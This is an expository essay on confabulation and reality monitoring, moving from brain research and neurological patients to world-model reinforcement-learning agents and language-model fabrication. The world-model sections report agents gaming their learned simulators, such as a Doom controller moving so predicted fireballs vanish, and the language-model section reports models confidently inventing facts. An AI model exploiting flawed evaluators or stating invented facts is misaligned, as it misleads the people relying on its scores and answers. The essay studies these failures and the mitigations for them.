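Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, explains how a brain might learn to tell an imagined pattern from a shown one. He borrows from a kind of machine learning that trains two networks against each other. One, the generator, produces artificial samples, such as pictures of faces. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated samples and estimates which are real. Training changes the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes, and changes the discriminator so that it makes fewer. Gershman suggests that the visual system works like the generator and an area at the front of the brain works like the discriminator. In his account, things look real to people when the discriminator classifies them as real.

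This would explain why feeling that something is real differs from being sure of it. Someone looking at bathroom wallpaper has the impression of seeing it sharply out to the edge of their vision, where the eye registers little detail. They are just as sure that the wallpaper continues behind their head, but they don't seem to see it there. On Gershman's account, the brain generates a convincing version of the wallpaper at the edge of their vision but not of the wallpaper behind them. His account is compatible with a threshold on signal strength, since a discriminator could learn that weak signals usually come from imagination. It could also learn to use other differences. Research on memory has found that memories of things people really saw contain more perceptual detail and fewer traces of their own thinking than memories of things they imagined.

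The same mathematics implies that this method has a limit. If real and generated samples are equally common, the best possible discriminator gives a sample this probability of being real:

p(sample | real) / [p(sample | real) + p(sample | generated)]

A good generator produces each sample about as often as the world does. The discriminator then puts the probability that any sample is real at about one half, which is no better than guessing. So the better the brain gets at imagining, the less it can tell from an experience alone whether it was imagined or perceived, and the more it needs other evidence, such as whether the person's eyes are open.

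Gershman calls his discussion of the brain "rampantly speculative", and he notes that nobody knows how real neurons could carry out this training. In machine learning, the programmer tells the discriminator during training which samples are real. A brain has no programmer, so it would need some other way to tell real signals from generated ones before its discriminator could learn to do so. It might start with easy cases, such as images that arise in the dark or with closed eyes, but it would still have to take some signals as real without having tested them.

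### From faint stripes to ordinary seeing

Dijkstra and Fleming deliberately used faint gratings. When they first tried 4% visibility, only 12% of people said they saw a real grating, and barely more than half of those gave the correct tilt. They raised the visibility to 7% for the main experiments. They also excluded 73 of the 400 people for performing poorly on a later test with the same gratings. The results therefore apply when the evidence from the eyes is so weak that a modest addition from imagination can change whether someone reports seeing a real grating.

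The participants also had no reason to expect a real grating, which strongly affected their answers. After the critical trial, they practised telling left-tilted from right-tilted gratings and were then asked again whether they had seen one earlier. In the first experiment, 55% changed their answer, mostly from "imagined" to "real". In the second, which had shown no grating, 60% did, and even more of the changes were in that direction. Once people knew that real gratings were common, many came to believe they had seen one that never existed. The rate at which people confuse imagination with reality is therefore not fixed at the initial 12%, even for faint stripes.

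Similar confusions probably happen outside the laboratory when signals are weak and people have something particular in mind. Scientific American gives the example of someone eagerly awaiting a visitor who keeps hearing a knock at the door. It also reports a 2016 study in which healthy people listened for sentences hidden in noise while silently saying the same words to themselves. Those more prone to hallucinations were more likely to report a voice, whether or not there was one. This may help explain why some patients hear voices, though their experiences are often much stronger and last much longer.

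None of these experiments shows that people often mistake an imagined apple for a real one on the kitchen table in daylight. Dijkstra and Fleming's model predicts that they would if the imagined apple were vivid enough, but nobody in the experiments had imagery that strong, so this is an extrapolation. A real apple also gives people much more evidence than a grating that fades into noise for a few seconds. It disappears when they shut their eyes, looks different as they walk round it, and resists when they pick it up. The participants had to answer from a single brief look, whereas someone who thinks they heard a knock can open the door to check.

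## Patients who see what is absent or give invented explanations

People who are losing their sight often can't see clearly enough to check whether what they see is real. *Charles bonnet syndrome with subsequent depression in acute angle-closure glaucoma* (D'Souza and Sugathan, 2026) describes a 63-year-old man who lost vision in both eyes after an attack of glaucoma and then had vivid hallucinations of animals and snakes. He was too embarrassed to mention them until he had a psychiatric assessment. His doctors diagnosed Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with damaged sight have hallucinations but usually know that the hallucinations are unreal. After reassurance and a low dose of a sedative, the hallucinations stopped.

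*Charles Bonnet Syndrome as Another Cause of Visual Hallucinations* traces the syndrome's name to a Geneva naturalist who described his sane, elderly grandfather's visions in 1760 and later had similar ones himself. Between 10% and 38% of people with vision loss have the syndrome, according to *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders* (Vin, Galbraith and colleagues, 2026). Some see only coloured patterns. Others see faces, buildings or marching figures, which may be tiny or larger than life and usually vanish within minutes.

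Vin and colleagues think the brain makes up for a weak signal by relying more on its priors, much as the woman in the dark would trust her memory of the room if she judged distance badly. This fits a case in Somoza-Cano, Abuyakoub and colleagues (2021), *Nonpsychotic Hallucinations and Impaired Vision*, in which a 93-year-old man hallucinated while his glasses were away for repair and stopped when his vision improved. But most people with poor sight never hallucinate, so a weak signal can't be the whole explanation.

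Patients have several clues that the hallucinated figures aren't real. The figures make no sound, nobody can touch them, and they are in sharp focus while real objects look blurred. Shutting one's eyes is a poor test because the hallucinations tend to fade, just as a real object would disappear from view. If the brain judged an image real whenever its signal passed a fixed strength, images this vivid should pass. Either the threshold moves, or the figures look real and the patient judges that they aren't.

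This insight isn't always complete. *¡ I see presenters in my house !* (Queipo De Llano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues, 2021) describes an 80-year-old woman who saw television presenters at home and knew most of the time that they weren't real. *Kaleidoscope in the Mind* (Philip and Sebastian, 2025) discusses under the same syndrome an 83-year-old man who saw men with guns in his kitchen and believed they lived in his loft.

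### Blind patients who say they can see

Anton's syndrome is much rarer. People with it are blind, usually because of damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, but they don't know they are blind. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man with old damage at the back of the left side of his brain who then had a large bleed on the right. His pupils still reacted to light, but he could recognize objects only by touch and didn't blink when something moved towards his eyes.

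Four days after he arrived, the patient could give his name, the month and the name of the hospital. He also told the doctors that he could see. When they showed him a pair of scissors, he said it was a white coat. He also misnamed a watch and, when corrected, insisted that he was right. Ferreira and colleagues couldn't rule out delirium, which might explain some of his answers, but he was clear-headed enough to follow simple commands.

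*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, by Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects but maintained that she could see. When asked about the doctor's tie, she answered quickly but incorrectly. She felt for the cutlery on her tray and accepted help with her meals, so part of her behaviour had adapted to the blindness she denied.

Neurologists call such answers confabulation. A person who confabulates gives a false account without realizing that it is invented. Researchers first studied this in people with memory loss who filled the gaps with invented events, but they now also use the word for false accounts given by people with many other conditions.

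It can be hard to tell whether a patient with Anton's syndrome is confabulating about an experience or accurately describing a hallucination. In *When visual metacognition fails*, Michel, Gao and colleagues retell an older case in which a doctor held up a comb and the patient described a small exercise book. When the doctor asked whether the image might come from memory, the patient answered, "I do see that there is an exercise book." Other patients describe nothing. One admitted he couldn't say how many fingers his doctor was holding up, but when the doctor reminded him he had claimed to see well, he shouted that he could.

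### What separates insight from its absence

Hallucinations alone can't explain why these patients think they can see, because blind people with Charles Bonnet syndrome also hallucinate but know they are blind. Damage to the visual areas isn't enough either, since *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* points out that most people blinded by such damage don't deny being blind. Gabriel Anton, who described the syndrome in the 1890s, suggested that the damage cuts the visual areas off from the speech areas, which then supply an answer without any information. Michel and colleagues object that patients who had only lost this connection should still be able to show in other ways that they know they are blind.

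They propose that people notice a loss of sight by comparing what they see with what they expect to see, and then drawing a conclusion about their own eyesight. This can go wrong in three ways:

- The brain fills the gap with images of its own, and the person takes them for perception. This would explain the exercise book.
- The damage also destroys the ability to form the expectation, so there is nothing to compare the missing signal with. Someone who can no longer imagine colour may not notice that it has gone.
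- The comparison works, but damage to the systems that monitor the mind prevents the person from revising their belief about their eyesight.

In each case the person goes on believing what they believed before, because no error has registered. Surprisingly, the account implies that a partial loss of sight should be easier to notice than a total one, since the person can still form some expectations. Several patients did first realize they were blind when some of their sight came back. The man who misnamed the watch did not admit that his vision was poor until around the time he could recognize things held close to his face. The woman who answered wrongly about the tie eventually asked a nurse to light some candles because the room seemed dark, and her doctors took this as a sign that she could now perceive some light.

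Milder versions are common. Many people lose half their field of view after a stroke, and studies have found that between 19% and 88% of them don't notice, depending partly on how soon after the stroke researchers asked. In a study of 153 people with a disease of the central retina, 56% were unaware of blind patches, some as large as a hand at arm's length. One man who had lost all colour vision blamed poor lighting. When asked whether he minded eating colourless food, he said that you just know what colour food is, and that spinach is green. His answer was correct, but it came from what he knew about spinach rather than from seeing its colour.

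Vin and colleagues suggest that people with Charles Bonnet syndrome keep their insight because the damage affects the early stages of vision and spares the higher areas that distinguish imagined signals from real ones. Studies of Anton's syndrome are broadly consistent with this. Pini, Bisio and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, link the syndrome to damage in the visual areas on both sides of the brain, together with broken connections between the frontal and parietal regions that control attention. *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia* (2023) compares 267 sites of brain damage in people who were or weren't aware of a loss of vision or strength. According to Michel and colleagues, it connects Anton's syndrome with regions involved in memory and self-monitoring. But both studies used scans of healthy people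 to infer which connections the damage affected, so they identify connections to investigate without establishing what had failed in any one patient.

A better comparison would be between people who have the same illness and differ only in their insight. Conti, Accinni and colleagues (2026), in *Conscious vision*, came close to this with 32 people who had hallucinations caused by Lewy body disease, a form of dementia. Thirteen said they had always known at the time that they were hallucinating, and 19 said they had known only sometimes or never. In these 19, activity in the visual areas was less closely coordinated with activity in regions that respond to prediction errors, though only on the right side of the brain. They also scored much lower on a short test of planning and self-control, averaging 7.5 against the other group's 11.8. The two groups did not differ in how the visual areas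 were connected to the regions that Conti and colleagues associate with reality monitoring.

This supports the idea that insight depends on registering a mismatch, but the evidence is thin. Conti and colleagues made twelve comparisons between the two groups but corrected their result for only three, and it wouldn't have passed a correction for all twelve. They call the study exploratory. Patients also had to recognize their past experiences as hallucinations to answer the question, so some of the "unaware" group had insight by the time of the interview.

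Real hallucinations often differ from the ones philosophers imagine. Dolcini points out in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* that they can be fragmentary and that people often recognize them as hallucinations. Someone with Charles Bonnet syndrome who knows about their damaged eyes has a defeater for the belief that there are snakes in the room, and uses it to reject that belief. The patient with the exercise book also had a defeater, because the doctor had just suggested that the image came from memory, but it didn't change his belief. On Pryor's view, the look of an exercise book might have justified that belief before the doctor spoke, but it would be hard to argue that it still did afterwards.

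### The chicken claw and the snow scene

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found confabulation in people whose vision was working. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres of the brain. Each hemisphere then receives what appears on the opposite side of the field of view and controls the opposite hand, but only the left one usually speaks. In Gazzaniga's best-known experiment with such a patient, the steps were these:

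1. The patient looked at the middle of a screen. A chicken claw appeared briefly on the right, so that only his left hemisphere received it, and a snow scene appeared on the left, so that only his right hemisphere received it.
2. He chose a related picture with each hand from a set in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.
3. The experimenter asked why he had chosen them.

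The shovel went with the snow, but the hemisphere that had to answer had information about the chicken claw and none about the snow. The patient could also see his own hand pointing to the shovel. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes the start of his reply: "Oh, that's simple." He said the claw went with the chicken and, as *Creative brains* reports, explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop.

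*A little history goes a long way* describes another test, in which experimenters showed the words "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood up and explained that he had needed to stretch. These explanations are sensible guesses about why someone might point to a shovel or get out of a chair, but the patients gave them as reasons they already knew. In the shovel experiment, half of the answer was correct, since the patient did choose the chicken because of the claw, and nothing in his reply distinguished that half from the invented one.

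Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does. *Creative brains* describes it as unable to tolerate uncertainty, which seems too strong. According to *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients*, split-brain patients typically say they saw nothing when a picture appears only to the right hemisphere, so they can evidently report a gap in what they have seen. They confabulate when someone asks why they did something, a question that implies they know. In *Split-Brain*, a review of this research, a patient called Joe draws a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appears to his right hemisphere, and his comments show no insight into why he drew it.

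### Choosing one face and defending the other

Few people have had this operation, and those who have also had years of epilepsy, so they might not explain their choices the way other people do. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to test 120 healthy people. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and on some trials asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice.

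Each participant saw 15 pairs of faces. On three of the trials where participants were asked to explain their choice, the experimenter had hidden a second photograph behind each of the first two and gave them the face they had just rejected. Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 13% of these trials, or about 26% if we include everyone who said later that something had seemed wrong. Those who could look at the faces for as long as they liked noticed more often than those who had two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

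Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. One man who had picked a woman without earrings said he liked the earrings. The researchers found no clear difference between explanations of real and swapped choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

Some participants may have noticed the swap but been too polite to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Politeness can't account for most of the result, because at the end the researchers asked those who hadn't reported anything whether they would notice such a swap in an imagined experiment, and 84% said they would.

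Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) found the same thing in a supermarket, in *Magic at the Marketplace*. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one, but when they tried it again, the researchers had secretly switched it for the other. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to two moral questions. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of the view they had given a few minutes earlier.

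How often people notice a swap depends on how they explain their choice. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. People evidently have more information about their choices than they normally use.

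People handed the wrong photograph can't be remembering why they chose it, because they didn't. The experiments therefore show that people can explain a choice convincingly without remembering their reasons, and without noticing that they are doing so. But this doesn't show that people invent their reasons on ordinary trials, when they are holding the photograph they chose and may remember what they liked about it.

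### Four identical pairs of stockings

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had made the broader claim in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and actions. They argued that when people explain themselves, they draw on general theories about why anyone would behave that way, and are right only when the theory happens to be right.

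In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They talked about quality, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. In another study, people who had memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but they said they  chose it because it was the best-known brand or they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to other people, whose guesses about what would influence a person closely matched the participants' explanations. They argued that if an outsider can give the same reasons, the participants probably weren't observing anything private.

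Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the theory is hard to refute, since Nisbett and Wilson could say that any participant who gave a correct explanation had relied on a theory that happened to be right. They also pointed out that the experimenters detected an influence by comparing groups of people, whereas each participant had been in only one group, so a shopper could not learn by introspection what most other shoppers chose.

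Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have correctly explained their choice of stockings. If people looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred the latest one whenever they saw no difference, position affected which pair seemed best. A shopper who said "it seemed the best" would then have given the immediate reason for the choice.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, pointed out that it matters when people report their thoughts. People who think aloud while solving a problem can say what is passing through their minds, but those who have to explain a decision afterwards may have to guess, because they have forgotten or never attended to what the experimenter wants to know. This fits the 80% that Petitmengin and colleagues found, and it counts against the claim that people have almost no access to how they decide.

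These objections don't rule out a more modest claim, that people often can't tell whether they are remembering a reason or working out a plausible one. An account is grounded if what it describes helped to cause it. People sounded about as sure and specific when they explained a swapped photograph as when they explained a real choice, so a fluent answer isn't evidence that an account is grounded, just as Roxanne's ten matches weren't evidence that her gauge worked. The same problem arises when a language model describes how it reached an answer. Sincerity isn't evidence of grounding either, because it only rules out lying, and the man with the shovel believed the explanation he invented.

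To tell whether an explanation is invented, a listener needs evidence that would have been different if it were, such as the other photograph or a record of what appeared on the left of the screen. Checking whether the explanation is true isn't always enough, because it can be true without being grounded, like the answer about spinach. The experimenter has to change the cause and see whether the explanation changes too. The trick with the photographs instead kept the choice the same and changed only what participants believed they had chosen, and the reasons they gave matched that belief.

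## An artificial agent trained inside its own simulated world

The woman who denied her blindness still walked into objects, so she kept encountering evidence against her belief. Engineers can deprive an artificial agent of even that kind of evidence by training it entirely in a simulation generated by a neural network, where it can collide only with what the network predicts. They can then move the agent to the real environment and measure how much its success depended on the network's mistakes.

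AI researchers call a generative model of this kind a world model. They usually train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to get more reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy.

### Three networks and a room full of fireballs

The best-known early case comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. Their agent plays a level of the video game Doom in which monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at it. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives. A run stops after 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and an average above 750 over 100 runs counts as solving the level. The agent has three parts:

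- The compressor turns each image from the game into a code of 64 numbers.
- The predictor takes the current code, the agent's action and its own memory of earlier steps, and gives probabilities for the next code and for the agent's death.
- The controller chooses an action from the code and the predictor's memory. It has only 1,088 adjustable numbers, compared with about 4.4 million in the compressor and 1.7 million in the predictor.

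Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 runs in which the agent acted at random, and trained the compressor and the predictor on the recordings. The controller then practised without the game. The predictor supplied a code, the controller chose an action, and this repeated until the predictor forecast the agent's death. An evolutionary algorithm tried many controllers and favoured those that survived longest. A controller played the real game only at the end.

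Results from a racing game gave reason to expect training in the simulation to work. The controller in that game trained on the real track, and access to the predictor's memory raised its average score from 632 to 906, so the predictor had learned something true about how the game unfolds. In Doom, the result depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the simulation is. The table gives average scores and their spread.

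| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

An agent that acted at random scored 210 in the real game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard scored 820. Someone choosing a controller by its simulated score would have picked the first controller, which nearly always survived to the end of the simulation but did no better than the random agent in the real game.

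### Monsters that never fire

Two things went wrong at low temperatures. The predictor allows for several possible next steps, such as a monster firing or not firing, and a low temperature makes the likelier option even likelier. In a simplified version, the simulation raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the predictor gives a 1% chance of a new fireball at each step. A full run then contains about 21 fireballs at temperature 1, but only about one run in five has a fireball at 0.5, and practically none do at 0.1. Ha and Schmidhuber report that at 0.1 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The controller trained at that temperature didn't have to exploit anything, and it couldn't learn to dodge.

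In the other failure, the controller exploited the predictor's errors. In early experiments, it found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all during some runs. If a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear. No such trick exists in the real game. The predictor had learned from random play, so its predictions were poor in situations that random play seldom reaches, and the controller scored higher by going there. The controller also had access to the predictor's memory, as if a player could read the inner workings of the game. The scores don't show how much each failure contributed at 0.5.

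More randomness brought the fireballs back and made the tricks unreliable. A trick works by steering the predictor into one particular wrong continuation, so it fails whenever the simulation takes another, while stepping out of a fireball's path works in most of them. But the randomness didn't correct the predictor, which couldn't keep track of how many monsters there were. At a temperature of 1.30, the simulation was so hard that the controller learned less, though its scores in the actual game also varied less. Simulated scores fell as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to return to the actual game to find that 1.15 was the best setting.

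### Why a search finds the errors

An agent can exploit errors in its model without intending to cheat. Suppose 1,000 plans would each actually earn 10 points, and the model's predictions are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest predicted score will appear to earn about 13 points, and the extra 3 are entirely error. With only ten plans, the highest prediction would be about 1.5 points too high. *Second Thoughts* (2026) gives this as a reason why searching many imagined action sequences can favour errors in the model. Like natural selection, the search favours whatever has the highest payoff, which here is the payoff the model predicts.

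An agent can learn to rely on a model's errors if they stay the same each time the model assesses a plan, as they do in this example. If the errors changed at random from one attempt to the next, they would average out. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that random errors in the reward, if they are zero on average, make a standard method of reinforcement learning noisier but don't bias it. The higher temperature in Doom worked partly because it made the model's flaws less dependable.

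Better models reduce the problem but can't quite eliminate it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another that does better in reality. The paper proves that, in worlds with finitely many states and actions, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable when the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies. The exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as reality does or rank them all equally. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

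The proof shows that a wrongly ranked pair exists. It doesn't show that training will find one, or that the mistake will be large enough to matter. The paper therefore also works out how bad the mistake can be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, let H be the number of steps the agent effectively looks ahead, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place at any one step. Rearranging the paper's formula gives

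ε = δH(H − 1) / [1 + δ(H − 1)]

If one policy scores more than ε higher than another in the model, it can't score more than ε lower in reality. With δ at 0.01 and a horizon of 10 steps, ε is about 0.8, out of a possible total reward of 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it is about 50 out of 100. A model that is 99% right at every step can therefore be badly wrong about which policy is better over a long horizon. Most models will do better than this worst case, but an agent searching for high scores may find the cases where they don't.

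### Diamonds from recorded play

The most successful line of world-model agents is Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and others. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents its third version, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch in Minecraft, which requires gathering materials and crafting a series of tools first. It learned this from about 1,400 hours of its own play, so it could keep comparing its model with the game.

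In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 only on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no contact with the game until the test. The agent first learned to imitate the players and then practised in its world model. Several features of the training limit how much the agent can exploit the world model's errors. Each imagined sequence starts from a moment in the recordings. The agent is penalised for straying far from the behaviour it learned by imitation. The world model learns from an ordinary mixture of recordings, because training it only on successes would make its predictions too optimistic.

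The team then ran 1,000 one-hour games. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of them and made an iron pickaxe in 29%, compared with 11% for an imitator built on Google's Gemma 3 model. Practicing in the world model worked better than imitation alone, especially at the harder stages. These scores come from the real game, where the agent could no longer benefit from flaws in the world model.

Hafner and colleagues also tested the model separately by asking a person to carry out 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall. The person completed 14. In the best of the earlier models, the person completed 5, and after a few blocks that model tended to fill in large structures the player had never built. These results are good evidence that Dreamer 4's model is accurate in ordinary use, but a person building a wall doesn't search for errors as a learning agent does. Objects in the player's inventory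 also sometimes change, and the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, while an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

### Asking five predictors instead of one

An agent that can't return to the real environment needs some other sign that its model is unreliable. One common approach is to train several predictors on the same data and treat their disagreement as a warning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula

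adjusted reward = r − λu

where r is the predicted reward, u measures the uncertainty, and λ sets how heavily to penalize it. Suppose a shortcut promises 10 points and the usual route 7, but the predictors disagree about the shortcut by 4 and about the usual route by 0.5. With λ at 1, the shortcut is worth 6 and the usual route 6.5, so the agent keeps to the usual route. If all the predictors make the same mistake about the shortcut, they don't disagree, and the agent takes it.

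*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows the penalty at work on a model of a four-legged robot. Without it, the policy earned more in imagination but visited more states about which the predictors disagreed. As the penalty grew, the gap between imagined and tested performance shrank, though so did the imagined reward. (The tests used a simulator, not a physical robot.)

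How well this works depends on how independent the predictors are. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined the released version of RWM-U, which has five predictors for the same type of robot. The predictors' disagreement was generally larger where the errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps ahead, but it greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the about 68% expected if the disagreement had been correctly scaled.

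This is partly because the five predictors share one underlying network, like fuel gauges wired to one sensor. The software also starts all five from their average prediction at each new step, so they can't drift apart as their errors build up. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own prediction, the figure rose to 33%. A larger λ could make up for a warning that is always too weak by the same factor, but not for one that falls further behind at every step. Singh didn't train a policy, so the study doesn't show how much this would harm a robot.

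Even separate predictors may make similar predictions about a situation absent from their training. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model also estimate how much experience supports each prediction. Doubt is 2 / (2 + S), where S is the amount of evidence, so it is 0.5 when S is 2 and 0.01 when S is 198. Trust in an imagined sequence shrinks with each doubtful step. After ten steps with a doubt of 0.1, less than 40% of the trust remains, and the agent gives correspondingly less weight to later steps.

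In the team's own tests, this measure gave a warning before each of 20 falls, while the usual measure, based on how spread out the prediction is, missed them all. An agent that acted on the measure reached a goal in 190 steps instead of 362. These are small demonstrations, and the model learned its estimate of experience, so that estimate could also be wrong.

### Failed grasps that look like successes

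Agents can also limit the damage by returning often to the real environment. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans only a short way ahead and makes a new plan after every real step. On the one task where its developers compared predicted and actual rewards, the difference was small, which they attribute to the short horizon and constant replanning.

Several teams now train robots with world models that generate video, because real practice is slow and can break things. *WoVR* (2026) identifies false predictions in long imagined sequences as a central obstacle. According to *VLAW* (2026), one cause is that the models are trained mostly on videos of successful demonstrations, which makes them too optimistic. In 240 action sequences from four robot policies, *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models tended to show the robot completing grasps that had failed. Its own model cut the average error in predicted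 success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator.

VLAW has the robot try the task, then retrains the model on the results, including the failures. The retraining has to continue as the robot learns. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations a changed policy gets into, and describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that sends each updated policy's attempts back to the model. *WorldSample* (2026) combines real practice with generated experience and reports an average success rate of 82% over five tasks, against 56% for HIL-SERL, a method that practises only on the real robot. Generated experience can evidently be useful even when the model is imperfect, as long as real attempts keep correcting it.

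A high score inside a model is not good evidence that the model is accurate. If training rewards an agent for whatever raises its score, a model with exploitable errors can produce a high score as easily as an accurate one, or more easily. In Doom, a simulated score of 2,086 should have aroused suspicion, because no controller came close to it in the actual game.

The trouble comes from the search for high scores, though, so a policy that hasn't trained in a model can be a fairer test of it. *WoVR+* (2026) ran two policies on each of three tasks, 120 times in its world model and 120 times on a real robot. The success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97, but this is based on only six pairs of numbers, and the team made the comparison before using the model for reinforcement learning. Policies that had trained inside the model would be a harder test, because they would have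 had the chance to find its errors.

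## Language models that state invented facts with confidence

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a generative model of text that produces words likely to follow the ones it is given. People also use it as a source of facts, and when it lacks the one they want, it often produces a plausible falsehood. AI researchers usually call this hallucination, but "fabrication" describes it better because the model isn't misperceiving anything.

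In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. Patients who confabulate also answer fluently without the information they need, but researchers can trace much of the problem in language models to how developers train and test them.

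### Birthdays that appear once

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, raises the probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next. The model learns spelling, grammar and the fact that a date usually follows "was born on", because these patterns recur constantly. It also learns the capital of France, which many documents mention. But birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday is missing from the text, the model can learn to give a date but not which one.

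Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They compare producing statements with what they prove is an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Half the test items are true statements and half are errors picked at random. To use a language model as the judge, they accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

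error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's statements that are false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and how often they occur in real text. δ is a weak measure of calibration, and pretraining tends to keep it small by training the model to match the frequencies in the text.

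Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, and the judge rejects them all. The judge misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is ½. Since the judge accepts nothing, δ is zero. If "I don't know" is not counted as a valid reply, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random date would be wrong.

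A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its output would look nothing like the training text, so δ would be large and the formula would no longer guarantee any errors. Some systems can therefore avoid fabrication. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer questions using a database and a calculator and decline everything else. The result applies to models that closely imitate a large body of text without having seen every fact in it.

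How often such a model fabricates depends partly on how many facts appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthday statements in that text are about people whose birthday appears exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors concern people whose birthdays the model never saw, since it may well have memorized the ones it saw once. The share of birthdays seen once estimates how common the unseen ones are. Alan Turing devised this method of estimation. If a fifth of the birds a naturalist has recorded belong to species seen only once, the next bird has about a one-in-five chance of belonging to a new species.

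The exact theorem subtracts terms from that 20%, and they matter unless the collection is very large. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8% for a million birthday statements and about 18% for a hundred million. The theorem also assumes that facts are random and that each can be stated in only one way.

Some errors have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Counting letters is simple, but the model receives text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably gets it right. Models also invent references to books and articles, although publications usually appear in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026),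 the peer-reviewed version of the paper, suggests that this is because a neural network is a worse way to store titles than a database.

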